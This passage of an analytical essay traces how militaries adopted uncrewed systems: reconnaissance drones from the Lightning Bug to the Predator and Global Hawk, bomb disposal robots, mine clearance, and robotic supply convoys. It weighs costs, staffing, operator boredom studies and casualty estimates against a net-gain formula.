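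| When? | When the machine gets cheaper or the job gets deadlier | When the price falls or the organisation becomes more flexible | After a shock gives believers money or power |

The boom in drones after 2001 can't show whether beliefs and service rivalries mattered more than costs, because the wars increased demand for surveillance, eased budget limits and strengthened drone advocates all at once. A better test is an aircraft that changed little while its potential buyers changed.

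### One aircraft, three buyers

In the 1980s the engineer Abraham Karem built Amber, a drone that could fly for more than 30 hours, for the Pentagon's research agency. No service adopted it. The Pentagon cancelled the programme, Karem's company failed, and the contractor General Atomics acquired the design and an offshoot, the GNAT 750.

The next buyer was the CIA. Strickland's *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* describes how James Woolsey, the agency's director from February 1993, wanted to watch the war in Bosnia, where satellites gave only a few minutes of coverage a day. The Pentagon's drone office offered him a system that would take over a year and cost at least $100 million. A CIA engineer and pilot whom Strickland calls Jane told Woolsey that her team could do it much sooner. The team had the GNAT over Bosnia in roughly six months, with all its equipment fitting into one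 cargo plane. When one of the first two aircraft crashed in testing, Woolsey continued the project because the crash had killed no one.

The Pentagon bought the GNAT's successor, the Predator, as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft in 1994, according to the National Security Archive (2014). The Air Force showed little interest at first. Then the Army became serious about drones, and the Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, took control of the Predator. He told his generals that the Army and Marines would otherwise decide its future.

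Net gain explains the CIA's choice well, because no person or satellite could do the job. Money alone explains it badly, since the much richer Pentagon was slower. Horowitz's second factor explains it better than money does, because Jane's team had already spent years on the radio relay that the drone needed. Rivalry best explains the Air Force's change of mind, because another service was about to take the Predator, while the drone had not suddenly become cheaper or the job deadlier. Rivalry may not be the whole explanation, though, because satellite navigation had recently made drones more useful, and the shooting down of the pilot over Bosnia, whom rescuers reached six days later, had shaped Fogleman's view of them.

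Schneider and Macdonald describe the Air Force's role in detail but say very little about the CIA's. A review that the CIA published in March 2026 objects that this leaves their argument untested on its most promising case, since the agency pioneered the Predator. The objection is fair, especially because so much intelligence money went into drones. The CIA's history partly supports their argument, because Woolsey was the kind of champion they describe. He had admired Israeli drones since the early 1980s, and his staff joked that he saw a drone as the answer to every problem. But he wanted the GNAT because it could stay overhead, and saving pilots was at most a side benefit. Rhodes, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, also thinks the book should have explored the demand for long flights in more depth. Strickland was Woolsey's staff officer on the project, so his account probably flatters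 the CIA, although he reports that Jane's manager was her fiercest opponent.

*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), a study of ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes, points to a similar mixture of causes. Grant found that the services adopted drones when they had a military problem to solve and steady money, while ideas and culture strengthened or weakened the case. The Predator's first job was long surveillance because of need and cost, and the Air Force ended up running the programme because of rivalry between the services.

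## How did machines take over reconnaissance?

Reconnaissance fits the niche-first pattern better than most military jobs because the flights are long and the places most worth photographing usually have the best defences. Even so, the American services adopted uncrewed aircraft for this work, dropped them and started again more than once between the 1940s and the 1990s.

Uncrewed B-17s sampled nuclear clouds from 1946, but the Air Force went back to pilots about two years later. Fear of losing a pilot over the Soviet Union revived interest in drones. Ehrhard traces this to September 1959, when a contractor asked two Air Force officers, who were weighing the risk of a U-2 pilot being captured, about turning target drones, the small jets used for air defence practice, into reconnaissance aircraft. The idea became urgent when Gary Powers was captured eight months later. A senior Pentagon official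 still blocked a purpose-built drone, to save the money for a fast crewed spy plane. The secret National Reconnaissance Office then spent a little over $1 million on converting four target drones, which were ready in 91 days.

### The Lightning Bug

The converted target drone became the Lightning Bug, the main American reconnaissance drone of the Vietnam War. A C-130 transport carried it under a wing and released it in flight. The drone then flew a programmed route of up to 1,300 miles, sometimes only 300 feet above the ground, and took photographs on film. Back over friendly territory it opened a parachute, and in later years a helicopter caught it in mid-air. A jet flew the film out for developing, so commanders usually waited days for the pictures. Nearly 30 people worked directly on each mission.

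The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 3,435 drone sorties in the Vietnam War. Before the 1973 ceasefire, the drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets, mostly because of navigation errors. A drone drifted off course by about 3% of the distance it flew, or six miles after 200 miles. That mattered little for photographs from 50,000 feet, but the North Vietnamese shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones in late 1965. Low-level flights became the norm, and they had to pass within a mile of the target.

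Some drones were meant to be shot down. In February 1966, one flew into the path of a Soviet-built SA-2 missile, recorded the missile's guidance and fuse signals, and transmitted them to a crewed aircraft at a safe distance until the explosion destroyed the drone. American engineers used the data to build jammers that protected pilots.

Ehrhard concludes that drones improved reconnaissance but saved few lives, so multiplying their 3,435 sorties by the loss rate of crewed aircraft would overstate the lives saved. In December 1972, during a heavy bombing campaign around Hanoi, monsoon cloud kept most crewed reconnaissance aircraft away. At the peak of the attack, the Air Force flew 77 drone sorties and only 12 sorties by crewed RF-4Cs. Commanders would not have sent pilots into those areas in that weather, and certainly not to act as bait. With no crewed flight to compare against in the net-gain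 formula, a drone that missed half the time was still worth sending.

Drones also flew only about 3% of American reconnaissance sorties over the whole conflict and 12% in 1972, when crewed aircraft flew 3,853 sorties and many aviators died or became prisoners. Drones couldn't take over those flights, despite the danger to crews, because each drone needed so much support that the unit managed less than one combat sortie a day.

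After Vietnam the Air Force prepared for war in Europe, where air defences were much stronger. It tried several new drones and modified the Lightning Bug, but they cost too much for the little they could do there. By 1979 all these programmes had ended, and the Air Force had disbanded its drone group.

### Predator and Global Hawk

Two later inventions removed the Lightning Bug's main weaknesses. Satellite navigation gave a drone's position cheaply and precisely. A satellite radio link let a crew beyond the horizon steer the drone and see its pictures without waiting for film. The Predator had both, and a radar that could see through cloud.

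Predators first flew over Bosnia in the mid-1990s, and in the Kosovo war of 1999 they passed the positions of targets to a command centre that directed strike aircraft. By September 2001 they had logged more than 6,600 combat hours in five deployments. Their main attraction was how long they could stay over an area, which suited them to the dull work of surveillance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), two F-16s needed six minutes to deliver the bombs that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, but finding him had taken 6,000 hours of Predator flying, or 250 days of continuous watching.

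Global Hawk flies at about 60,000 feet for some 30 hours. The Air Force intended it to replace the piloted U-2, so it is a fairer test than the Lightning Bug of whether a machine can take over a job that people were already doing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders flew it within range of enemy missiles because nobody was on board. It made 5% of the high-altitude flights but accounted for 55% of the urgent targeting of air defence equipment, according to the U.S. Air Force (2005). The U-2 had done the same task over Kosovo, so danger to the pilot does explain the use of a machine here.

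The case for endurance is sometimes overstated. *Roadmap for Robotics* compares the U-2 and the Global Hawk on a survey of Darfur, in Sudan. A U-2 would spend three hours over the area and map about 3% of it, while a Global Hawk would spend 20 hours there and map 58%. The Global Hawk would stay almost seven times as long but map about 19 times as much. Something besides endurance must account for the rest of the difference, such as a different sensor or flight pattern, but the magazine doesn't explain it.

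### Why the air was easier than the ground

A drone at 50,000 feet has almost nothing to hit. Operators can plan its whole route beforehand, and nothing along the route is likely to change. The Lightning Bug could drift six miles off course and still return, whereas a truck would run off the road if it drifted six feet.

Engineers automated flying long before driving. In the 1980s Boeing built Condor, an experimental drone with a 200-foot wingspan that flew itself from take-off to landing. When its rudder jammed during one flight, the software moved the other control surfaces to compensate and landed the aircraft safely. Condor never entered service, but it showed that software could fly an aircraft without a human pilot.

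Each failure also did little harm. If a Lightning Bug didn't return, the unit sent another. A missing photograph might delay a decision, but it rarely put anyone nearby in danger. In the formula, the added chance of failure, *q*, was high, but the loss from each failure, *L*, was small.

Drones could navigate the sky easily partly because people kept other aircraft out of their way. Over Kosovo, planners gave crewed and uncrewed aircraft separate airspace. At home, military drone operators needed special authorisation to fly among other traffic, and the 2001 roadmap criticised aviation authorities for treating each flight as an extraordinary event. A drone loses much of its advantage over a driverless truck when it has to share the sky with other aircraft.

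### Did the drones save money?

Taking out the pilot sounds like a saving, but the roadmap found little sign of one in development costs. It compared what four pairs of aircraft had cost by their first flight, in the dollars of 2000:

| Type of aircraft | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude reconnaissance | U-2: $243 million | Global Hawk: $205 million |
| Attack | F-16: $103 million | X-45: $102 million |
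| Fast reconnaissance over defended territory | SR-71: $915 million | D-21: $174 million |
| Stealth | Have Blue: $103 million | DarkStar: $134 million |

The D-21 seems inexpensive partly because it was an offshoot of the SR-71 family and much of its engineering already existed. It also failed on all four of its operational missions over China. On one, the drone kept flying until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia, and on another, a Navy ship ran over the film package.

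Aircraft cost roughly $1,500 per pound of empty weight, and the seat, canopy, oxygen and displays for one pilot weigh about 3,000 pounds. Removing them from a $30 million F-16 saves around $5 million, but the crew then needs a control station on the ground. If the station costs as much as one converted aircraft, the buyer must convert five aircraft to break even, and one station must be able to control all five at once. In 2001 the planners forecast larger savings from drones designed from scratch. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003) concluded that drones built to the standards of crewed aircraft would cost about the same to buy.

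Both groups hoped to save on operations instead, because drone crews can do most of their training in simulators. According to the roadmap, crewed aircraft spend over 95% of their flying time on training, but crewed reconnaissance aircraft spend only 50%, so the possible saving was smaller in the one job that drones were already doing. The Predator's record is some evidence that the saving was real. By 2004 it had flown nearly 100,000 hours, 68% of them on operations, compared with the roadmap's 50% for crewed reconnaissance.

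Drones had already proved expensive to operate in Vietnam. In 1969 the Air Force spent $100 million buying low-altitude drones and $250 million operating them. These figures excluded some of the support the drones needed, such as 75 flights a month by crewed electronic warfare aircraft.

In 2012 the Pentagon proposed retiring a large part of the Global Hawk drone fleet and keeping the piloted U-2, because the drone had turned out to be no cheaper to operate. Two years later Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel proposed retiring the U-2 instead. He called it a close decision and said that Global Hawk's operating costs had come down. Congress stopped both plans, and the Air Force kept flying both aircraft. Cost per flying hour is a weak reason to choose either aircraft, since the ranking can reverse in two years. It also depends on how much each one flies, because flying more hours spreads out the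 fixed costs.

Accidents also reduced the savings. When the Air Force began catching Lightning Bugs by helicopter, it lost 40% of the drones, and their film, during recovery alone. By 1972 more than 98% of recoveries succeeded. An Israeli review of accidents over 80,000 hours of drone flying attributed most of them to flight controls, engines and mistakes by operators on the ground.

### The dull part moved to the ground

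Keeping one Predator or Reaper over an area around the clock took about 170 people, according to an Air Force spokesman in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. Global Hawk took about 260, including some 160 analysts who studied the images. Another report in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives roughly 180 for a Predator or Reaper patrol. At that rate, the Air Force's 65 patrols needed 11,700 people. According to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, they came from more than 30 career fields and included mechanics, pilots and the sensor operators who point the cameras.

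A crewed patrol of the same length would also need mechanics, analysts and several crews, so these totals don't prove that drones use more labour. They do show that little of the labour disappeared. Crews worked the long flights in shifts from the ground, and demand for this work grew quickly.

The Air Force couldn't find enough people to fly its drones. Its requirement for drone pilots rose by 76% in the years after fiscal 2013, while the requirement for fighter pilots stayed about the same, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In fiscal 2019 it had 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorised positions, a shortfall of 20%, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) also describes discussion groups at three drone bases, where participants mentioned strain from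 shift work and intense operations. Those groups don't represent all crews, but the auditors were worried enough to ask the Air Force to track whether it was recruiting and keeping enough people to give crews time away from combat.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes drone missions as often monotonous, leaving operators tired, distractible and at risk of missing things. It also reports that researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the dreary displays used in laboratory tests, in which case better screens could help. Others think any automation that turns an operator into a monitor makes lapses more likely, however good the screen is.

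### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when one person supervises several largely autonomous vehicles. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis that Cummings supervised, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Software failures spoiled the data for nine of the 39 volunteers. The remaining 30 had an average age of 23, and just over 40% had military experience.

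Each volunteer supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The software planned the routes, and the volunteer had to find and track hidden targets and approve attacks on hostile ones. The researchers designed the work to be slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, only four targets appeared in the session, and the software prompted the volunteer to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Three volunteers at a time sat in a mock control room with snacks, phones and the internet, while a camera recorded them. The best performer could win a $250 gift card.

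The required tasks took up less than 2% of the session, but volunteers kept themselves busy for 11.4% of it by asking for extra plans and searches. That share was about the same in all three groups. Volunteers were distracted for 44% of the session, mostly by reading, phones, email and homework. They gave the screen their full attention for 34% and half-watched it while doing something else for the remaining 22%.

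Volunteers who did more found targets faster but tracked them worse, because their changes interrupted software that tracked well when left alone. People who paid more attention tended to score higher, though the relationship was weak among the 30 volunteers. Cummings and colleagues found that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up, who scored 1% below the winner, looked away for almost a third of the session but checked back regularly enough to step in when the software needed help.

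That is encouraging for work that can wait a few minutes, but less so for a lookout who has to notice a single figure leaving a house. The volunteers were also mostly civilians who took part for one paid afternoon, while real crews do this for years, on missions that Hart puts at 8 to 12 hours.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had volunteers do two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts helped people who were distracted for much of the time but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods, so a supervisor would need to know which kind of operator was on shift before using alerts.

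### Who controls the drones now

The pilot shortage has since eased. The GAO later reported that the Air Force has filled more than 100% of its drone pilot positions since 2022 and no longer borrows pilots from crewed aircraft. Drone pilots are also more likely than other pilots to accept retention bonuses. The Air Force takes this as a sign that their quality of life is decent, but it gave the GAO no evidence about their workload.

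In 2026, how people control a reconnaissance drone still depends largely on its size. Soldiers steer small ones by hand or give them a route of satellite coordinates. The Reaper, which stayed in service after the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, has a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, although software now picks out objects in some drone video. Global Hawk flies its planned route by itself while a crew supervises and changes the plan when necessary. In Ukraine, where cheap drones do much of the scouting, Kofman estimated in 2025 that people still piloted nearly all drones.

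Despite their numbers, drones have not fully replaced crewed reconnaissance aircraft. By 2025 the Air Force had retired most of its Global Hawk drones, and the crewed U-2 was still flying.

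## How did machines take over bomb disposal?

In 1971 and 1972, bombs in Northern Ireland killed eight of the British Army's bomb disposal operators. The Army had arrived there in 1969 unprepared for a bombing campaign, and its teams still worked much as they had in the 19th century, with one or two men dealing with each device by hand.

In 1972 the Army's chief bomb disposal officer happened to mention the problem to Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, who worked on military vehicles. Miller put remote controls on the chassis of a motorised wheelbarrow, and the machine kept the name Wheelbarrow. An MP praising him in Parliament in 1998 said he had come up with the idea before anyone asked for it and had built several prototypes, largely in his spare time (Hansard, 1998). Unlike the Predator, the Wheelbarrow was developed without a big budget or rivalry between services.

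### What the robot does

The first Wheelbarrow robots were meant to tow a car bomb to a safer place and let it explode there, according to Intersec (2018), a security trade magazine. Operators soon mounted a "Pigstick" on the robot instead, a device that fires a jet of water to break up a bomb's circuit, usually without setting it off. This let them disable a bomb where it stood without walking up to it. The early robots also delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools, according to *Goliath*, a post on the bomb disposal history blog Standing Well Back. People later used bomb robots as weapons in much the same way.

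Later robots had better cameras, arms and sensors. The PackBot, a 42-pound tracked robot from the American company iRobot, was the first ground robot that US forces used widely. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018) describes a version with an explosives detector on its arm. From about 1,000 feet away, a soldier could use a joystick to drive it under a vehicle or raise its arm to look into a truck's cab. Soldiers had previously held the detector themselves, which put them close to the bomb.

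Driving is harder to automate than flying, but bomb disposal robots didn't need to drive themselves. The robot travels a few hundred metres at most, so an operator can usually steer it by radio. The work is slow, so the operator has time to stop and look again. The team can usually tell whether the tool worked, and if the bomb goes off, it destroys the robot rather than killing a technician.

Replacing a bomb disposal operator takes much longer than replacing a machine. The London police bomb squad wants recruits who typically have around 20 years' experience in the Army, according to *Explosive remit*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

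### From 22 robots to more than 5,000

The American build-up came three decades later and was much faster. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office (2007), which bought ground robots for the US Army and Marine Corps, gave these figures for Iraq and Afghanistan:

| Year | Robots | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | All in Afghanistan, with no repair support |
| 2004 | 162 | Mainly for bomb disposal; no single company could make that many, so five did |
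| 2005 | 1,800 | Mine clearance and security work added |
| 2006 | 4,000 | Engineers and infantry used them too |
| 2007 | Over 5,000 | The office looked at uses for special forces |

Duane Gotvald, the office's deputy manager, says in AFCEA's *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield* that American forces by then had more robots than armoured fighting vehicles in the region. Bearden put the average price at $100,000 to $200,000, though lighter models cost less. In September 2009 the Army paid $35.3 million for 486 PackBots, or about $73,000 each.

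The project office counted 30,000 robot missions in Iraq in 2006, with 11,100 bombs found and cleared and 150 robots destroyed. At one robot lost per 200 missions, replacements cost only $500 to $1,000 per mission at Bearden's prices. The iRobot machine that lasted 17 missions was either unusually unlucky or had a more dangerous job than most.

The count of 150 may be too low, though. *Ground Robots in War*, an October 2006 briefing by the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, reported that more than a thousand robots had been destroyed in total. Even if the true losses in Iraq were five times as high as the count, replacements would have cost $2,500 to $5,000 per mission, which a modest reduction in deaths could justify under the net-gain formula.

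Robots needed repair far more often than bombs destroyed them. Technicians made 16,000 repairs a year, more than one for every two missions. The rush also left the Army with more than 7,000 robots in so many variants that a soldier who changed units might have to learn a new machine. By 2018 the Army planned to replace most of them with three standard types.

Some people in the Army resisted using robots even for this unglamorous job. John Parmentola, who led the project to put the explosives detector on the PackBot, recalls that a colleague had to argue for it against "a culture that opposed using robotic systems". The resistance can't have been very strong, since the team built and tested the robot within 90 days of getting the money, and the military eventually bought more than 200.

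### Did orders fall when the bombings did?

Roadside bombings in Iraq fell sharply in 2008, so if danger alone drove the buying, robot orders should have dropped too. That June, StrategyPage's *Not Ready For Prime Time Robots* (2008) predicted that the Army would cancel most of the 7,000 additional PackBots and TALONs (a heavier robot from another maker) it had just ordered, under contracts that let it cancel any it didn't need.

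Demand for PackBots held up. iRobot reported shipping 951 military and industrial robots in 2008, more than double the 2007 number, and revenue in that division rose 28% to $134 million (*Q4 FY2008 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2009).

Shipments are a weak test, because a robot shipped in 2008 could have been ordered before the number of bombings fell. iRobot's backlog of unfilled orders did shrink over the year, from $26.1 million to $8.4 million. The chief executive blamed the timing of contracts, and orders in January raised the backlog to around $20 million.

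Later orders are better evidence. According to iRobot (2009), the $35.3 million purchase in September 2009 was the largest single military order it had ever received. In the first quarter of 2010, the company reported government and industrial robot revenue 76% higher than a year earlier. But StrategyPage was partly right, since by September 2009 the Army had used only about $125 million of iRobot's $286 million contract. These figures also cover only one manufacturer.

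Demand probably stayed up because the Taliban's bombing campaign in Afghanistan became stronger than StrategyPage had assumed it would, and because the Army was equipping more kinds of soldiers. iRobot described the PackBots under this contract as a tool for troops outside bomb disposal, such as route clearance teams and infantry, who could use them to check suspicious objects from a distance.

Danger explains well why the military bought its first few thousand robots, but later orders depended more on how many soldiers might encounter a bomb than on how many bombs went off that month. By then the military had also paid for repair centres and training, which made each additional robot easier to justify.

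### Did the robots save lives?

Bomb disposal robots have almost certainly saved lives, but it is hard to say how many. Popular accounts of the Wheelbarrow robot say that bombs destroyed more than 400 of them and that each loss saved at least one life. That estimate of lives saved is much too high, because operators take more chances with a robot, and without one they would sometimes have cleared the street and let the bomb explode.

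The best evidence that robots don't deserve all the credit is *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis on the British Army in Northern Ireland. By 2007 the Army had dealt with more than 56,000 incidents there and made over 6,300 homemade bombs safe. Seventeen bomb disposal officers and three other team members died, most of them in the early 1970s.

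The thesis examines every fatal incident, along with others that changed how teams worked, to explain why the work became safer while the bombers became more skilled. It concludes that the most important changes were in methods. After each death, the Army learned something about how bombers set traps and wrote rules that helped later teams avoid them.

This argument is convincing, but methods and equipment are hard to separate. The MP who praised Miller said the Wheelbarrow had itself led to radical changes in bomb disposal methods. The standard American procedure in Iraq also depended on having a robot, since teams were to send it first and use a bomb suit only where the terrain kept it out.

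Comparing deaths before and after 1972 doesn't show how much the robot contributed, because too much else changed. Bomb suits and portable X-ray machines improved during the conflict, and new laws made it harder to get the ingredients for homemade bombs. Operators also gained experience they had lacked in 1971.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the robot with a fall in deaths. Miller built it because 1972 was going unusually badly, and deaths tend to fall after such a period even if nobody does anything. With only 17 officers killed in almost four decades, one or two bad days can also change the numbers a lot.

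The MP said that bombers changed their tactics in response to the robot. If they made their bombs harder to deal with, a simple count would instead understate how much the robot helped. A fall in deaths also means little unless we know how many bombs teams handled in each period.

A better test would compare bombs that a robot could reach with bombs that it couldn't, in the same place and year. The American procedure created these two groups, although bombs on rough ground may also be more dangerous for other reasons.

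In Northern Ireland, one officer died for about every 370 bombs made safe. At that rate, clearing the 11,100 bombs that the project office counted in Iraq in 2006 would have killed about 30 officers. This estimate is rough, because the Northern Ireland teams had robots for most of the conflict, so the death rate without them was probably higher, and the two armies may have counted bombs differently. But it is more believable that robots saved tens of lives in a year than that they saved one life for each of the 150 robots destroyed.

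### How much is autonomous in 2026?

Very little of the work of disabling a bomb is autonomous. In January 2026 the US Navy and Marine Corps agreed to buy 34 T7 robots (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*). The T7 can lift nearly 300 pounds, but an operator still directs its arm, using controls that vibrate so that the operator can "feel" what the arm touches.

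Newer robots mostly automate scouting. In June 2026 the American company AeroVironment introduced a robot weighing less than 10 kilograms that can map a building without satellite navigation. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, the operator marks points of interest on the map and stays in control.

Remote control has lasted more than 50 years partly because it already keeps the operator out of danger and the team needs an expert there anyway to judge the device. Bomb makers also try to fool whoever comes to disarm their bombs, so software that worked on the last hundred devices could fail on the next, and a wrong decision could destroy a street.

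Engineers also had basic problems to solve. The project office's 2006 list of them included detecting moving people and vehicles, coping with bad weather and spotting holes in the ground. A year later, the office still listed depth perception and decision-making software as problems.

The main argument for giving bomb-disposal robots more autonomy is that their radio control can be disrupted. American troops used jammers to block the signals that set off roadside bombs, and Gotvald said that the jammers could also interfere with the robots' controls. A robot that could keep working without a radio signal would be useful in that situation. But some robots can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead, which solves much of the problem without new software.

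Software can do more in minefield clearance because the areas are so large. Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026, and the country plans to tackle 132,000 square kilometres, according to *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026). At that pace the military alone would need more than 800 years, although other organisations also clear land and surveys can rule out some of it.

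Remote-controlled machines already do part of this work. In Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, the US military used small robotic flails, which beat the ground to set off mines. In September 2026, Ukrinform's *Third Army Corps uses ground robots for mine clearance and assault support* reported that the corps was the first Ukrainian unit to clear mines with ground robots during an offensive.

New fuses are making it harder to check from a distance that a mine is safe. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) explains that deminers traditionally did this by moving the device remotely. Some fuses now react to magnetism or a nearby person, or wait for a programmed delay, so a mine that doesn't explode when a robot moves it may still kill the next person who approaches. Army bomb disposal teams in combat zones are suffering high casualties. Hewitson and Timtchenko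 see more promise in using drones and machine vision to find and identify mines before anyone gets close than in removing mines faster.

Autonomy has gone furthest at sea. Radio barely travels through seawater, so an underwater vehicle must either be connected by cable or work on its own. Searching the seabed is also long and repetitive. In November 2026 the shipbuilder HII and the electronics company Thales announced that they had demonstrated autonomous mine clearance from start to finish, with a system that includes an underwater vehicle that searches for mines with sonar (press release in Seapower Magazine, *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM*, 2026).

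Another company, Vatn Systems, sells an underwater vehicle that can both find and destroy mines. Marine Technology News' *Vatn Systems Launches Autonomous Mine Countermeasure System* (2026) reported in July that the vehicle had intercepted inert mines in tests and that the company expected it to be ready for use by the end of the year. Both announcements come from companies promoting their own products, and a test against inert mines is much easier than clearing a shipping lane in a war.

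Exhibitors at the Euronaval trade fair in November 2026 argued that navies were buying uncrewed vessels first for mine clearance and surveillance, according to Shephard's *All paths lead to autonomy*. This is the order we would expect if militaries adopt autonomy in niche jobs first.

But European navies still need people for some mine removals, even though the new machines are meant to keep divers out of danger (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*). The US Navy retired its only four minesweepers in the Middle East in 2025 and now relies on other equipment (Ceder, 2026, *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*). In October 2026 it was still choosing companies to develop new mine-clearing technology (Ceder, 2026, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*).

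## Why have supply convoys been slower?

The US Army has been slow to automate supply driving, even though the job is both dull and dangerous in a war zone and so should have been automated early under the niche-first pattern. Congress set a goal for uncrewed ground vehicles in 2000, and in November 2026 the Army was still testing self-driving vehicles on roads inside its own bases. By contrast, Ukraine's ground robots carried out over 25,000 missions in August 2026 alone, most of them to deliver supplies or bring back the wounded.

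### How dangerous were the convoys?

Eady, Siegel and colleagues (2009) estimated convoy casualties for the 2007 fiscal year in *Sustain the Mission Project*, a report for the Army Environmental Policy Institute. Counting soldiers and civilians killed or wounded, they estimated one casualty per 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one per 38.5 in Iraq. For water convoys, the rates were one per 29 in Afghanistan and one per 62 in Iraq.

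The Army didn't report how many convoys it ran, so these rates are rough. Eady and colleagues divided the fuel the Army bought in each country by the 97,818 gallons that a typical convoy of 16 full trucks could carry. If many trucks drove part-empty, there were more convoys and the casualty rate per convoy was lower. A senior Army official gave a lower figure in April 2013, saying that one in 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty (*Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical*, 2013). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one bomb can wound several people in the same convoy.

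The typical convoy in the 2009 study also put 48 people on the road, with a driver and a gunman in each of 16 supply trucks and four soldiers in each of four gun trucks. At the Afghan casualty rate, each person had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of death or injury per trip. If one casualty in ten died, roughly the usual share in those wars, the chance of death was about 1 in 11,000. At the British Army's loss rate in Northern Ireland, dealing with one bomb was some 30 times as deadly as one convoy trip.

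That makes the driverless truck a marginal case under the net-gain formula. It would take both the driver and the gunman off the road, which in Afghanistan would avoid about a 1 in 5,700 chance of a death per truck. That is slightly above the 1 in 6,250 at which the truck in the earlier example, whose costs were invented, broke even. In Iraq the chance was 1 in 9,300, which is below the break-even point. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for the truck, and counting breakdowns under fire would weaken it.

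Convoys caused so many casualties mainly because there were so many trips. The Army's lessons-learned centre counted 3,046 resupply casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2003 to 2007, which it put at 10–12% of all Army casualties. In Iraq the number peaked at 994 in 2004 and fell to 263 by 2007, while in Afghanistan it rose from 5 in 2003 to 75.

Militaries could also cut these losses without inventing a new kind of truck. One way was to use less fuel, which would mean fewer trips. Eady and colleagues calculated that a force of about 20 brigades would avoid 70 casualties over five years if it used 20% less fuel. A pipeline replacing the first 225 miles of the route from Kuwait would avoid about nine casualties a year. Armour was another option, though the heavier vehicles burned more fuel and so needed more convoys.

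### A deadline and two desert races

In the annual defence law in 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015. Supply trucks aren't strictly combat vehicles, but the goal gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a reason to find out whether a vehicle could drive itself across rough country.

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest without a driver or remote control. All 15 vehicles failed. The best one, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005 on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and the winner, from Stanford University, took just under seven hours.

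That was a lot of progress in 19 months, but the race left out much of what makes a convoy difficult. DARPA closed the course to other traffic and gave each team the route as a list of coordinates before the start, and nobody attacked the vehicles.

The need for robotic convoys was also greatest before the technology was ready. Resupply casualties in Iraq were highest in the same year that the best American robot car managed seven miles. By the time the Army began its main robotic truck programme in 2017, far fewer American convoys were on the road. The 2015 deadline had also passed, and people still drove nearly all the combat vehicles.

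### One driver in front

The Army's programme used leader-follower driving, which takes people out of most of the trucks but automates few of the decisions. A soldier drives the first truck and does the hardest part, which is choosing the road, the speed and the way round an obstacle. The trucks behind have no one aboard. Each is electronically linked to the leader and follows it using radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

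*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes the aim as three soldiers in a protected lead vehicle with nine loaded trucks following them. The system could handle four followers at the time, and the Army expected to reach nine in the 2030s. In September 2020, the Army began a year-long trial by fitting the equipment to all 60 trucks of a transport company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The purpose was to free soldiers from driving so that some could guard the convoy or sleep and the trucks could run around the clock, rather than to reduce the number of soldiers in the company.

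Johnson and colleagues write that the trucks could already follow a leader on any surface and in any conditions, "as if every truck had a full crew". Johnson commanded the company and Overton led the Army's work on the requirement, so they weren't neutral. The year before, RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) quoted the engineer Shawn McKay as saying that developers had mostly tested automated driving on well-kept roads with standard markings. An Army convoy, he said, might meet bad roads, open terrain and herds of animals while under attack.

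In a study sponsored by the Army, McKay's team at the research organisation RAND compared three kinds of convoy with current practice. The last column of the table applies RAND's percentages to the 132 casualties in fuel convoys that Eady and colleagues estimated for Iraq in 2007, assuming that casualties fall in proportion to the number of soldiers at risk.

| Type of convoy | Who rides in the supply trucks | Fewer soldiers at risk | Casualties avoided, out of 132 |
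|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck, and one soldier in each follower to monitor the system | 28% | 37 |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck only | 37% | 49 |
| Fully autonomous | Nobody | 78% | 103 |

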